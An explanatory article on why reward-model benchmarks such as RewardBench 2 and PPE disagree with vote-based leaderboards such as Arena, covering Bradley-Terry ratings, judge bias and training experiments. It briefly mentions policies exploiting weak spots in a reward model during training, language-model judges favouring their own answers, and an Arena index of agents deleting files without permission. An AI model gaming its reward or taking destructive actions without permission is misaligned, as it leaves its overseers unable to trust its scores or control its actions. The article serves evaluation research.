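# Why reward-model benchmarks and human-preference leaderboards disagree, and what this means for scoring helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

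## Reward models, their benchmarks, and leaderboards built from votes

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to reflect how good the answer is. Companies that build AI assistants use these numbers in training to adjust a language model so that its answers score higher. The result is a chat model, the finished model that people talk to.

Researchers test reward models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with answers already labelled better or worse. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of items on which the reward model gives the answer labelled better the highest score. Preference leaderboards rank chat models by people's votes between pairs of answers. The best known is Arena, a website that started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena.

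A more accurate reward model often fails to produce a chat model that people like better, even though the reward model steers the training. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), who built the benchmark *RewardBench 2*, advise developers against simply picking the reward model that ranks first on it. The same doubt applies to scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness (HHH), the three aims that developers often use to define an aligned assistant, because those scores also usually depend on someone comparing answers.

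### From pairs of answers to a chat model

Training from preferences starts with a language model that can already hold a conversation and a set of comparisons between answers. For example, a language model writes two answers to the prompt "My daughter is six and wants to know why the sky is blue." One describes sunlight bouncing around in the air, and the other describes Rayleigh scattering and the fourth power of the wavelength. A labeller marks the first as better, which makes it the "chosen" answer and the other the "rejected" one. Malik and colleagues count automatic checks against a known result and judgments by another language model, as well as people, among the ordinary sources of such labels.

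Developers then fit a reward model to many such pairs until chosen answers tend to score above rejected ones. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of predicting the next word. Developers build one because it can score answers that no labeller has read, and training requires far more judgments than a company could reasonably buy from people.

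In the last stage, the reward model grades answers from the language model being trained, which is called the policy. The standard method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which the policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a small update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats with new prompts. The answers in every round are on-policy, meaning they are sampled from the policy being trained rather than from other models. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the policy moves further from its starting point, because a reward model's scores are least reliable on text unlike the pairs it was trained on.

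Two other methods need less training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on a fixed set of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the chosen answers relative to the rejected ones. Best-of-N leaves the language model as it is. The model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. A reward model's downstream performance is how good the chat model is when that reward model is used to train it or to select its answers.

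Some reward models output a number from a specially trained last layer. A general-purpose language model can do the same job by acting as a judge, with written instructions to pick the best of several answers or to rate each one. Benchmarks rank judges and dedicated reward models in one list. For the judges, Malik and colleagues tried both kinds of instruction and reported whichever gave the better score, which gave judges a small advantage over dedicated reward models.

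### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models and most preference leaderboards rest on the same piece of statistics, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. It gives each competitor a strength s and ties the chance of winning to the difference between two strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

Here exp is the exponential function. If A and B are equally strong, the formula gives one half. If A is ahead by 2, it gives 88%. The formula depends only on the difference between the two strengths, so adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change the result, and the zero point of any such scale is a convention.

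To fit a reward model, developers let the competitors be two answers to the same prompt and the strengths be the reward model's scores. They then make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula by minimising log(1 + exp(s(rejected) − s(chosen))), averaged over all pairs. This quantity is 0.13 when the chosen answer is ahead by 2, 0.69 when the two are level, and 2.13 when the rejected answer is ahead by 2. The fit therefore improves most when answers ranked in the wrong order are corrected, and very little when the gap widens between answers already in the right order. Because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, the data don't show how scores on different prompts should compare. If a poem scores 4 and a proof scores 3, for example, the poem is not necessarily the better piece of work.

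On a leaderboard, the competitors are whole chat models. Each gets one strength, its Bradley-Terry rating, and the ratings are chosen together to best fit all the votes. In *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that introduced the site, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they switched from Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess, because Bradley-Terry ratings are the better statistical estimate. Arena kept the chess scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A 50-point lead means odds of 10 to the power 50/400, or about 1.33 to one, which is 57% of decided votes (votes that name a winner). A 100-point lead means odds of about 1.78 to one, or 64%. A gap that looks large in the ranking can therefore reflect only a modest difference to voters.

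Giving each chat model one number is a strong simplification, because it cannot represent a model that wins on code and loses on poetry, or a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Chiang and colleagues concede that real win rates may not follow the rating formula, but argue that with a suitable error formula, the confidence intervals around the fitted ratings remain valid in large samples when that assumption fails. Even with valid intervals, the ratings do not fully describe how two models compare, and each is still an average over whatever prompts and opponents the votes happened to cover.

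A reward model scores an individual answer from its text, even if nobody has compared that answer with another. A leaderboard rating applies to the chat model as a whole, so readers cannot tell from two models' ratings alone which one gave the better answer to a particular prompt.

### How researchers build a reward-model benchmark

Until 2024, developers mostly had no public way to compare reward models. In March of that year, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) announced RewardBench, the first benchmark and leaderboard for them. Each item had a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and the items covered chat, reasoning and safety. In the accompanying paper, *RewardBench* (2024), Nathan Lambert and colleagues describe choosing pairs in which one answer is better for a subtle but checkable reason, such as a bug in the other's code or a wrong fact. Guessing yields 50% because each item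 has two answers.

The benchmark became the standard one, and its weaknesses mattered more as scores rose. Like most benchmarks of its generation, it reused prompts from existing tests of chat models. A reward model's score could therefore seem to predict results on those tests partly because the prompts were the same. Malik and colleagues, most of them also at Ai2, compared the old benchmark with their new one and found that scores on the two agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for those the team had trained itself. They read this as possible evidence that outside developers had tuned their models to the first version.

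*RewardBench 2* therefore aims to use prompts that no benchmark had used. About 70% of its prompts are unreleased questions that real users typed to chat models, collected with consent through a project called WildChat. The team checked the prompts against twenty widely used tests of chat models to rule out overlap, and cut an initial pool of around 3,000 to 1,865. The answers come from 20 models, except for some that people wrote. The prompts fall into six domains, each with its own way of deciding which answer is right.

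| Domain | Prompts | What the right answer does | How the label comes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Makes no factual error | Two language models judge each answer separately, and a label stands only if they agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys an added constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program checks the constraint |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the correct result | A majority vote yields candidates, and the team checks every item by hand |
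| Safety | 450 | Declines a request that it should not fulfil | GPT-4o applies written criteria, and the team checks every item by hand |
| Focus | 495 | Stays on the user's question | The wrong answers respond to a slightly altered prompt, so the label follows from how the team made them |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any one of several correct answers | The team wrote the items by hand with some help from AI |

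These labels are not equally reliable. Whether a text contains the letter "u" is beyond dispute. Factuality labels are less certain, because two language models can agree on a claim and both be wrong, and the spot checks used in that domain will catch only some of these errors. A reward model trained on the verdicts of similar language models would share their mistakes and score higher as a result. None of the six domains takes its labels from a vote on which answer people like. Malik and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they regard preference labels as partly subjective and wanted tests in which one answer is correct.

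Outside the Ties domain, each item has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model gets credit only if it scores the right answer highest. Guessing yields 25% instead of the old 50%, which leaves more room between guessing and good performance. The extra wrong answers also make the item harder, even if each one is no harder to beat. A reward model that ranks the right answer above any single wrong one 80% of the time, with independent errors, ranks it above all three only about 51% of the time. This probably accounts for some of the average gap of about 20 points between the same reward models' scores on the two benchmarks.

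The Ties domain uses requests with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven. A reward model does well here if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between correct and wrong answers is bigger than the spread among the correct ones. Ties is the only domain in which the size of a score difference counts. In the others, a correct answer earns the same credit however narrowly it wins.

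The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, regardless of how many prompts each domain has. One item in Ties therefore moves the total almost five times as much as one item in Focus. Each domain gets one sixth of the weight only because there are six domains, so a reader who cares mainly about safety, for example, should look at the safety score.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a dedicated reward model with eight billion parameters, had the highest average score in the results that Malik and colleagues published, at 84.1. Large general-purpose models used as judges scored lower, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5 and Claude Opus 4 at 76.5. The Skywork model's performance varied widely by domain. It scored 98.4 on Focus but only 66.3 on precise instruction following, and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat it on math by 12 points. A rough calculation from the domain sizes puts the standard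 error of the Skywork model's average at about one point, so its two-point lead over the runner-up is only suggestive.

In June 2026, *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported a higher score, 86.8, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general-purpose language model that judged using a page of guidance written by the paper's method. This score is not directly comparable with the 84.1, because the paper left out the Ties domain and set aside 100 items from each of the other five to develop the guidance. That left only 60 items for testing precise instruction following. Skywork's older model averages 84.7 on the full set of items in those five domains. These results are not enough to say which of the two models is better.

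Without the guidance, the same DeepSeek model scored 68.3 overall in that paper. With it, the model's safety score rose from 68.0 to 96.4 without any retraining. A plausible explanation is that the model already had most of the ability it needed as a judge but lacked the benchmark's conventions, such as when an answer should decline a request. If so, any reward model's score partly reflects how closely its criteria for a better answer match those of the benchmark's builders.

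The Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* entry in a database of item-by-item test results covers 188 systems and marks the benchmark as not yet saturated.

### How Arena collects votes and turns them into ratings

Arena has no fixed prompts and no right answers. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) describes the procedure as it stood in November 2026. A visitor types any prompt, and two chat models picked by the site answer it side by side with their names hidden. The site reveals the names after the visitor votes for the answer they prefer. Follow-up prompts go to the same pair until the visitor votes, and then the site draws two new models. In the original version, Chiang and colleagues also offered the buttons "tie" and "both are bad". They asked for comparisons because it is hard to keep scoring consistent across a crowd of strangers, and they left the prompt box empty,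 hoping to collect what people really want to ask.

Arena's main safeguard is anonymity. According to its *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the official ranking only if the voter could not see which models were answering. Voters can get around this by asking a model who made it, so Arena removes such conversations. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), this filter removed just under 4% of votes in July 2025, and a second filter, which thins out prompts that many people submit repeatedly, removed around 10%. Two months later, Arena also began discarding votes from users whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal.

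Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to the remaining votes, with some corrections. Popular models appear in more battles than obscure ones, so Arena gives less weight to the kinds of battle that occur most often. The fit can also include features of the answers such as length and formatting, an adjustment called style control.

An Arena rating from late 2026 summarises a somewhat different mix of questions from one in 2024, even though the scale looks the same. Many people come to Arena to talk to one model of their choice, and since March 2026 the site has turned a tenth of those sessions into anonymous battles between two random models. Arena has counted the resulting votes since 12 May. These votes come from the middle of conversations, and their prompts are on average longer, harder and more often about coding. The voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as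 the one they had been talking to, so Arena added a term for each bias to the fit to cancel it out.

On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard ranked 427 chat models using 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026), compared with the roughly 240,000 votes Chiang and colleagues had in January 2024. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with a rating of 1,527, seven points above Gemini 4 Argon in second place. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a model with a seven-point lead is expected to win 51% of decided votes. The leader would be expected to win about 55% against the fifteenth-placed model, rated 1,493. Differences become obvious to a casual user only much further down the list. The leader would be expected to win 78% against Granite 4.1 8B, a small model rated 1,305.

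With gaps this small, the margin of error often matters more than the order. According to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Claude Fable 5 led in early September 2026 with 1,507 ± 5 on 27,189 votes, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 1,505 ± 4 on 72,099 votes. The intervals overlap almost completely, so these votes can't establish which model was stronger. Since November 2025, Arena has printed a "rank spread" next to each position to show this uncertainty. A model's best rank in the spread is one plus the number of other models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches higher than the bottom of its own. Headlines tend to give the position without the spread.

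By late 2026 Arena ran separate boards for text, search, images, video, documents and web development, and it had begun to rank models on evidence other than votes. The agent leaderboard, which opened in June 2026, covers models that carry out tasks with tools. It draws on users' behaviour, such as whether they download the resulting file or have to correct the model. In October Arena added an Alignment Index, which compares 27 models on failures such as deleting files without permission, across 90,000 sessions of real work. The text board, which most people mean by "the Arena ranking", is still based on users' preferences.

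Arena has rivals that apply the same statistical methods to votes from other groups of people. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes one that interrupts people's ordinary conversations with a model and asks them to compare that model's answer with one from a hidden second model. When the leaderboard launched in September 2025, the top model was rated 1,113. This rating cannot be compared with Arena's because Scale AI set its scale by assigning Llama 4 Maverick a rating of 1,000.

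## Three different things that "disagreement" can mean

"Disagreement" between reward-model benchmarks and preference leaderboards can refer to any of three comparisons. The first compares a reward model's ranking of many chat models, based on their answers, with the voters' ranking of the same models. The second compares a reward model's benchmark score with the leaderboard rating of a chat model trained using that reward model. The third compares a general-purpose model's score as a judge with its own leaderboard position as a chat model. Good agreement in one comparison is weak evidence about the other two.

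### Ranking many chat models with one judge

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training against a reward model fitted to people's choices.) Half of PPE is a set of 16,038 votes that 6,120 people cast on Arena between the answers of 20 chat models. A reward model or judge is given the same two answers as the voter and picks one. Its accuracy is the share of votes it matches, leaving out ties. Its picks also yield a ranking of the 20 chat models, which Frick and colleagues compare with the voters' ranking using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other.

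| Judge or reward model | Votes matched | Rank correlation with voters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as a judge | 67.7% | 0.96 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 62.0% | 0.65 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 |
| A rule that prefers the longer answer | 59.8% | 0.34 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 |

GPT-4o disagreed with almost one voter in three but still ranked the chat models in nearly the same order as the voters did. It reversed the voters' order in about 13 of the 190 pairs that the twenty models form. More surprisingly, the Skywork model in the bottom row had the lowest accuracy of all the systems tested, below even the length rule, but ranked the chat models about as well as GPT-4o did.

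### Why random errors average out and biases don't

Suppose that chat model A wins 57% of human votes against chat model B, and that a judge gets one vote in three wrong, at random. The judge credits A with two thirds of the battles that A won and one third of those that A lost, or 52.3% of all battles, so A still leads but by a smaller margin. After 100 battles, the judge's count puts A first about 68% of the time, compared with 92% for a count of the human votes. After 2,000 battles, the judge's figure rises to about 98%.

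More generally, a judge with a random error rate e multiplies the distance between A's win rate and 50% by 1 − 2e. The judge then needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many battles to determine the order with the same certainty as the votes, or nine times as many in this example. PPE has about 1,600 battles for each chat model, so a mediocre judge can produce a good ranking if its errors are random.

Suppose instead that a judge matches 90% of the votes but its errors all favour B, because B writes longer answers and the judge overrates length. A's share falls from 57% to 47%. This judge ranks B first about 73% of the time after 100 battles and more than 99% of the time after 2,000, so collecting more battles makes the wrong order more likely. It is far more accurate than the judge with random errors but worse at ranking these two models. The length rule in PPE fails in a similar way, since its errors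 consistently favour the chat models that write the most.

Accuracy on single pairs can't show whether a judge's errors favor particular chat models, because it counts all errors equally. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the usual tests of judges for this reason. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the judges most accurate on single pairs did not always produce the best rankings.

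A judge that treats every chat model alike can still rank them wrongly. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves that such a judge's scores can recover the true ranking when there are only two grades, such as right and wrong, but not necessarily when there are three or more. For example, suppose bad, middling and good answers are worth 0, 1 and 2 points, and a judge grades them correctly except that it gives 2 points to four in five middling answers. A model whose answers are half good and half bad should average 1.0, and it does. A model with 90% middling and 10% bad answers should average 0.9 but gets 1.62, so the judge ranks it above the better model.

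Biases of this size occur in practice. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found that language-model judges placed every search ranker built on a language model above reference rankings that human assessors had rated higher.

The most recent test on Arena votes gives less favourable results than PPE. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five language models re-judge 4,000 Arena battles from 2025 between nine chat models, showing each pair of answers in both orders. Of the 36 possible pairs of chat models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each reversed the voters' order in two, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in six, and GPT-6 Luna in 15. A random ranking would reverse 18 on average. Han and Kim ran Luna with its reasoning switched off and can't tell whether the model or the setting caused its poor result. They had registered a prediction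 that the typical judge would closely reproduce the voters' ranking, but the data did not support it.

The choice of chat models probably explains part of the difference from PPE. PPE used 20, ranging from small open models to the best of early 2024, while Han and Kim used nine, all of them strong. Gao and colleagues found that agreement with Arena falls sharply when a judge ranks models of similar strength, even after they excluded pairs of models that voters had not clearly separated.

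Bias explains some of the disagreement too. Voters placed Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine, while the Opus and Sonnet judges, which come from the same company as Claude Opus 4, placed it fourth. All five judges rated the Mistral and Alibaba models lower than the voters did. Han and Kim also looked at 23 pairs of chat models in which voters had favoured one by at least 60 to 40, and checked whether each judge would settle on the voters' choice within 100 verdicts. Haiku and Flash-Lite failed on one pair each, Sonnet on six, Opus on eight and Luna on 16. On those pairs, more verdicts from the same judge would probably not have helped much.

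### Why no judge can match every vote

The best possible accuracy on Arena votes is well below 100%, because two visitors who see the same pair of answers may vote differently, and a judge that reads only the text has no information about which of them is voting. If a share q of visitors would choose the first answer, a judge does best by picking the answer the majority prefers, which matches the vote with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is larger. The ceiling on accuracy is the average of that larger number over all battles. If visitors split 80 to 20 on half of the battles and 60 to 40 on the other half, the ceiling is 70%, and GPT-4o's 67.7% would be close to it.

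Nobody knows the highest accuracy a judge could reach on PPE, because each battle has only one vote. Combining several language-model judges raised accuracy only to 68.6%. Han and Kim cite an analysis by Arena in which twelve models judged 1,460 battles from 2026. When all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. The votes could be very noisy, or the twelve judges could share tastes that voters lack. Han and Kim can't tell which explanation is right from their own data either. Three of their judges all contradicted the voter in 15.8% of battles, when independent errors would have produced 3.5%. But the same three judges shared only one wrong conclusion about which of two chat models voters preferred overall, as might happen if much of the disagreement came from noisy votes.

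The ceiling also helps explain how a judge with low accuracy can rank well. Suppose that 57% of visitors prefer A's answer to B's on every prompt. A judge that always picks A's answer will match only 57% of votes, but it will rank the two correctly after one battle because its verdicts vary less than the votes. Haiku and Flash-Lite behaved somewhat like this. They needed only 25 verdicts to settle on the voters' favourite in 22 of the 23 clear pairs, while the votes needed 50 or more in eight. Something similar may explain the Skywork model's odd result in PPE, though Frick and colleagues did not test this.

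Accuracy on votes therefore means something different from accuracy on *RewardBench 2*, where the labels are supposed to be correct and a perfect reward model could score close to 100. A judge model can also rank chat models well but be poor at spotting errors. GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing on the hard pairs in *JudgeBench* (Tan et al., 2025), in which one answer is objectively correct.

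### A reward model's score and the chat model trained with it

Judging an Arena battle is a different task from scoring answers in training, and a reward model could easily be good at one but not the other. The two answers in an Arena battle come from different chat models, so a judge can do well partly by recognising the stronger model's style. In training, the reward model has to tell better answers from worse ones when they all come from one policy and are much more alike.

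Frick and colleagues designed the other half of PPE with this in mind. It has 2,555 prompts from tests of mathematics, science, coding, general knowledge and instruction following, and a program can check the answers to all of them. Each prompt comes with 32 answers sampled from a single language model. The team drew pairs from these, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. Athene-RM-70B did best, picking the correct answer in 69% of pairs, compared with 46% for the length rule.

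Even a good score on this half does not guarantee a high leaderboard rating, because the rating also depends on the starting language model and the developers' prompts, training method and settings. A weak reward model applied to a strong starting model can easily yield a better-liked product than the reverse. The comparison is informative only if everything except the reward model stays the same, and such experiments are expensive. Frick and colleagues ran one with nine reward models and found that a reward model's agreement with the voters' ranking of chat models had almost no bearing on how well people liked the result. In LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, the same team suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and rank correlation to choose a judge for comparing finished models.

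### How well a model judges and how well it answers

The best chat models don't seem to be the best judges of answers. At the top of the *RewardBench 2* table, Skywork's small specialised reward model came out ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, general-purpose models that can also write answers. This result doesn't conflict with any leaderboard, because the Skywork model outputs only a number and so has no leaderboard rating to compare. It does show that a small model can learn to pick the labelled answer without being able to write it.

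Among models that do both jobs, the two abilities tend to go together. Four general-purpose models appear both near the top of Malik and colleagues' table and among Han and Kim's nine. Voters and *RewardBench 2* rank them in the same order, with Gemini 2.5 Pro first, then Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Four models are too few to prove much, since they would fall into the same order by chance one time in 24. Han and Kim also used a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

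Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, made the case on a larger scale. They had 15 language models answer the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests taken from Arena users, and scored each model by having GPT-4o compare its answers with a baseline model's. They then had the 15 models judge the same pairs of answers, and scored each on how well its verdicts matched GPT-4o's. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97 after Liu and colleagues discarded the half of the pairs on which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. With all pairs included, the correlation was 0.79. Both scores depend on GPT-4o's verdicts, so a model with similar preferences to GPT-4o's would do well at both tasks.

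Liu and colleagues therefore turned the judging test into a benchmark, AlignEval, and compared it with Arena's rankings, which come from people. Over 23 models, the correlation was 0.86 with GPT-4o's verdicts as the answer key and 0.89 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. These are strong results for a benchmark that doesn't use a model's own answers, but judging ability itself may not explain them. IFEval, in which a program checks whether answers obey simple formatting instructions, reached 0.92 on the same 23 models. The models ranged from one with two billion parameters to Gemini 2.0 Flash, and almost any sensible test will separate strong models from weak ones over a range that wide.

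The relationship is much weaker near the top. For the ten models that Arena ranked highest, the published scores give a correlation of only 0.37 using GPT-4o's answer key and 0.47 using Claude's. Qwen 2.5 72B was tenth of the 23 on Arena but third as a judge by GPT-4o's key. Claude 3.5 Haiku was eighth on Arena, but as a judge it scored below Mistral Small, which was fourteenth on Arena. Correlations from only ten models are rough, but these fit what Gao and colleagues found about models of similar strength.

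The choice of answer key also affects the rankings. GPT-4o's key placed an earlier version of GPT-4o second, and Claude's key placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet first. Arena reported in September 2026 that language-model judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. However, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that a strong model may favour its own answers because they are better, and that earlier studies could not determine whether this was so because they relied mostly on subjective tasks.

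There is also evidence against a close link. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the National University of Singapore, compared models' leaderboard ratings with how often they rejected bad answers and found that a high rating did not predict good judging. In Han and Kim's study, the larger Claude models predicted Arena votes less well than the smaller Haiku. They suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but did not test this.

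On balance, a model's score as a judge separates strong chat models from weak ones fairly well, but it is a poor predictor of which of two leading models people will prefer. The score also stops being informative once developers train for it. Liu and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a model as a judge could raise its AlignEval score without improving its answers. Skywork's reward model is an extreme example of the effects of such training.

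### From benchmark accuracy to alignment, step by step

People usually care about these comparisons because they want to infer something about alignment from a benchmark score. Written out, the inference has five premises:

1. The reward model is accurate on the benchmark.
2. The benchmark's items resemble the answers that the reward model will meet in training and use.
3. Training turns the reward model's accuracy into better answers from the chat model.
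4. Voters reward the same qualities as the benchmark's labels.
5. What voters reward is alignment.

If all five premises hold, a developer who picks a more accurate reward model should get a better-aligned chat model with a higher leaderboard rating. Each premise can fail while the other four hold. Someone who is 90% confident in each and treats them as independent should be only 59% confident in all five.

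Premise 1 is uncertain because a small lead may be noise, and developers may have tuned a reward model to the benchmark. Premise 2 is doubtful wherever the benchmark's builders made the wrong answers artificially. In the Focus domain of *RewardBench 2*, for instance, the wrong answers respond to a slightly different prompt, a mistake that a policy in training may seldom make. Premise 3 concerns the training process, which can go wrong even when the reward model ranks every benchmark item correctly.

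PPE gives a direct reason to doubt premise 4, because it tests the same reward models against both votes and correct answers. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B matched only 59.1% of votes, slightly fewer than the length rule, but it ranked third of 16 systems on the pairs with one correct answer, with 64%. A developer who chose by votes would have passed over one of the top systems for correctness.

Whether premise 5 is true depends partly on how "alignment" is defined. Liu and colleagues use the word for a model's general ability to follow instructions and give helpful, high-quality answers, and they treat Arena's ranking as the best available measure of it, though they acknowledge that the site may be biased. Under that definition, the premise is true almost by definition. If alignment also includes being honest when the truth is unwelcome and refusing some of the user's requests, the premise is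 an empirical claim that votes alone can't establish. In July 2026 Arena launched a separate leaderboard that takes factual accuracy into account as well as preference.

The three comparisons test different parts of this chain. If a judge ranks chat models the same way voters do, that supports premise 4 for the judge's own criteria, but it doesn't test premise 3 because no model has been trained. Comparing a general-purpose model's score as a judge with its own rating doesn't directly test any of the premises. Only the comparison between a reward model's benchmark score and the rating of the chat model trained with it tests the first four premises together, and a disappointing rating doesn't show which of them failed.

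## Experiments that test whether benchmark scores predict better chat models

In September 2024, Frick and colleagues collected human votes on Arena for the nine chat models from their training experiment. Most other experiments measure the outcome with automatic tests or a language-model judge, which costs far less but doesn't show whether people prefer the resulting chat models.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

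Every training run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. Frick and colleagues collected 8,000 prompts and sampled 16 answers to each from this model, 128,000 in all. Each reward model scored all 16 answers to a prompt. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and the answer at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The team used the same random ranks for all nine reward models. Each reward model produced its own set of 8,000 pairs from the same answers, and the team trained one chat model on each set using DPO with identical settings.

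For six days, Arena matched the nine chat models against one another and against three unaltered Meta models. It collected 12,190 votes, or about 2,000 battles per model, which was enough to estimate each rating to within about ten points.

| Reward model used in training | Rating of the chat model | 95% interval | Votes the reward model matched in PPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1,216 | 1,206–1,226 | 66.6% |
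| Athene-RM-8B | 1,209 | 1,199–1,219 | 64.6% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1,204 | 1,194–1,212 | 62.1% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1,200 | 1,191–1,209 | 59.1% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1,189 | 1,181–1,198 | 60.6% |
| None (the starting model) | 1,178 | 1,168–1,187 | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1,176 | 1,166–1,185 | 62.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1,173 | 1,163–1,182 | 56.6% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1,173 | 1,163–1,182 | 61.0% |
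| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1,172 | 1,163–1,180 | 59.3% |

Training with the best reward model raised the chat model's rating by 38 points, which corresponds to winning about 55% of decided votes against the starting model. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is almost nine times as large, was rated only 12 points higher, at 1,228. Four reward models produced chat models whose entire intervals were above the starting model's. The votes showed no clear difference between the other five chat models and the starting model, though four of the five had lower ratings.

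A reward model's size poorly predicted the rating of the chat model trained with it. Nemotron, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated chat model, and the InternLM2 reward model with seven billion parameters produced one rated 31 points higher than the 20-billion version did. Style control barely changed the ratings, so voters' preference for long or heavily formatted answers explains little of the spread. With style control, the best chat model scored 1,209, the starting model 1,177 and Nemotron's 1,170.

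### Which scores predicted the ratings

Frick and colleagues compared the ratings with dozens of scores for each reward model. Accuracy on human votes correlated best with the ratings, at 0.77. How closely a reward model's ranking of chat models matched the voters' ranking had almost no relation to the ratings. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model had a rank correlation of 0.95, but training with it brought no measurable gain. Training with OffsetBias, whose rank correlation was only 0.69, produced the fourth-best chat model. The team attributes this to the fact that accuracy tests a reward model one pair at a time, while a ranking averages over many pairs and hides the detail.

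Accuracy on the pairs with one correct answer also predicted the ratings, but less well. The correlation, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.60, or about 0.75 for the mathematics pairs alone. Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy on its weakest categories of prompt predicted the ratings slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest this is because a policy can exploit any weak spot during training. A rise from 0.77 to 0.80 across nine reward models is no evidence for that explanation, though it may well be true.

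Among these nine reward models, those that scored higher on the original RewardBench, the standard benchmark at the time, tended to produce chat models that people rated lower.

### How much nine reward models can establish

With nine reward models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. More votes would hardly narrow it, because the ratings are already fairly precise and the uncertainty comes from having so few reward models. The correlation calculated from the accuracies and ratings in the table above is 0.71 for all nine models, but drops to 0.28 without the two Athene models. The 0.77 was also one of the highest of dozens of correlations, so a repeat of the experiment would probably find a lower value for the same measure.

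Four of the nine people who wrote the PPE paper had also helped build Athene. Visitors voted without seeing the models' names, so this overlap can't have swayed them. But a team that works with Arena's data every day is well placed to build a reward model that suits Arena's visitors, so its success is weaker evidence about reward models built elsewhere.

The prompts also made a strong correlation more likely. Of the 8,000 training prompts, 7,000 came from the same pool of Arena conversations as the votes in PPE, and Arena's visitors then judged the results. Accuracy on Arena votes is therefore likely to be less informative for a developer whose users ask other things or want other things from an answer.

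The choice of reward models probably pushed in the opposite direction. Frick and colleagues picked popular, recent reward models with high RewardBench scores, reasoning that these would be the hardest to tell apart. A narrow range of scores weakens a correlation even when the underlying relationship is strong. If r is the correlation across all reward models, and u is the spread of scores in the selected group divided by the spread in the whole population, the expected correlation within the group is

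ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

assuming that the relationship is linear with the same scatter throughout. For example, a correlation of 0.8 falls to 0.55 in a group with half the spread. With only nine members, such a group could by chance show anything from about −0.2 to 0.9. RewardBench may therefore have separated good reward models from bad ones quite well in 2024 and still have been useless for choosing among the best.

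The experiment also covers only one starting model and one training method. That method, DPO, never lets the policy find new kinds of answer that the reward model overrates. Frick and colleagues point out that PPO may require a reward model with different qualities.

### Picking the best of 16 answers

Malik and colleagues used test scores in place of votes, which let them study many more reward models. In their first experiment, the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each prompt in seven tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning, factual knowledge and instruction following. Ai2 had trained this model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) but not yet on preferences. Each of 113 reward models then picked the answer it scored highest for each prompt, and the team graded only those picks.

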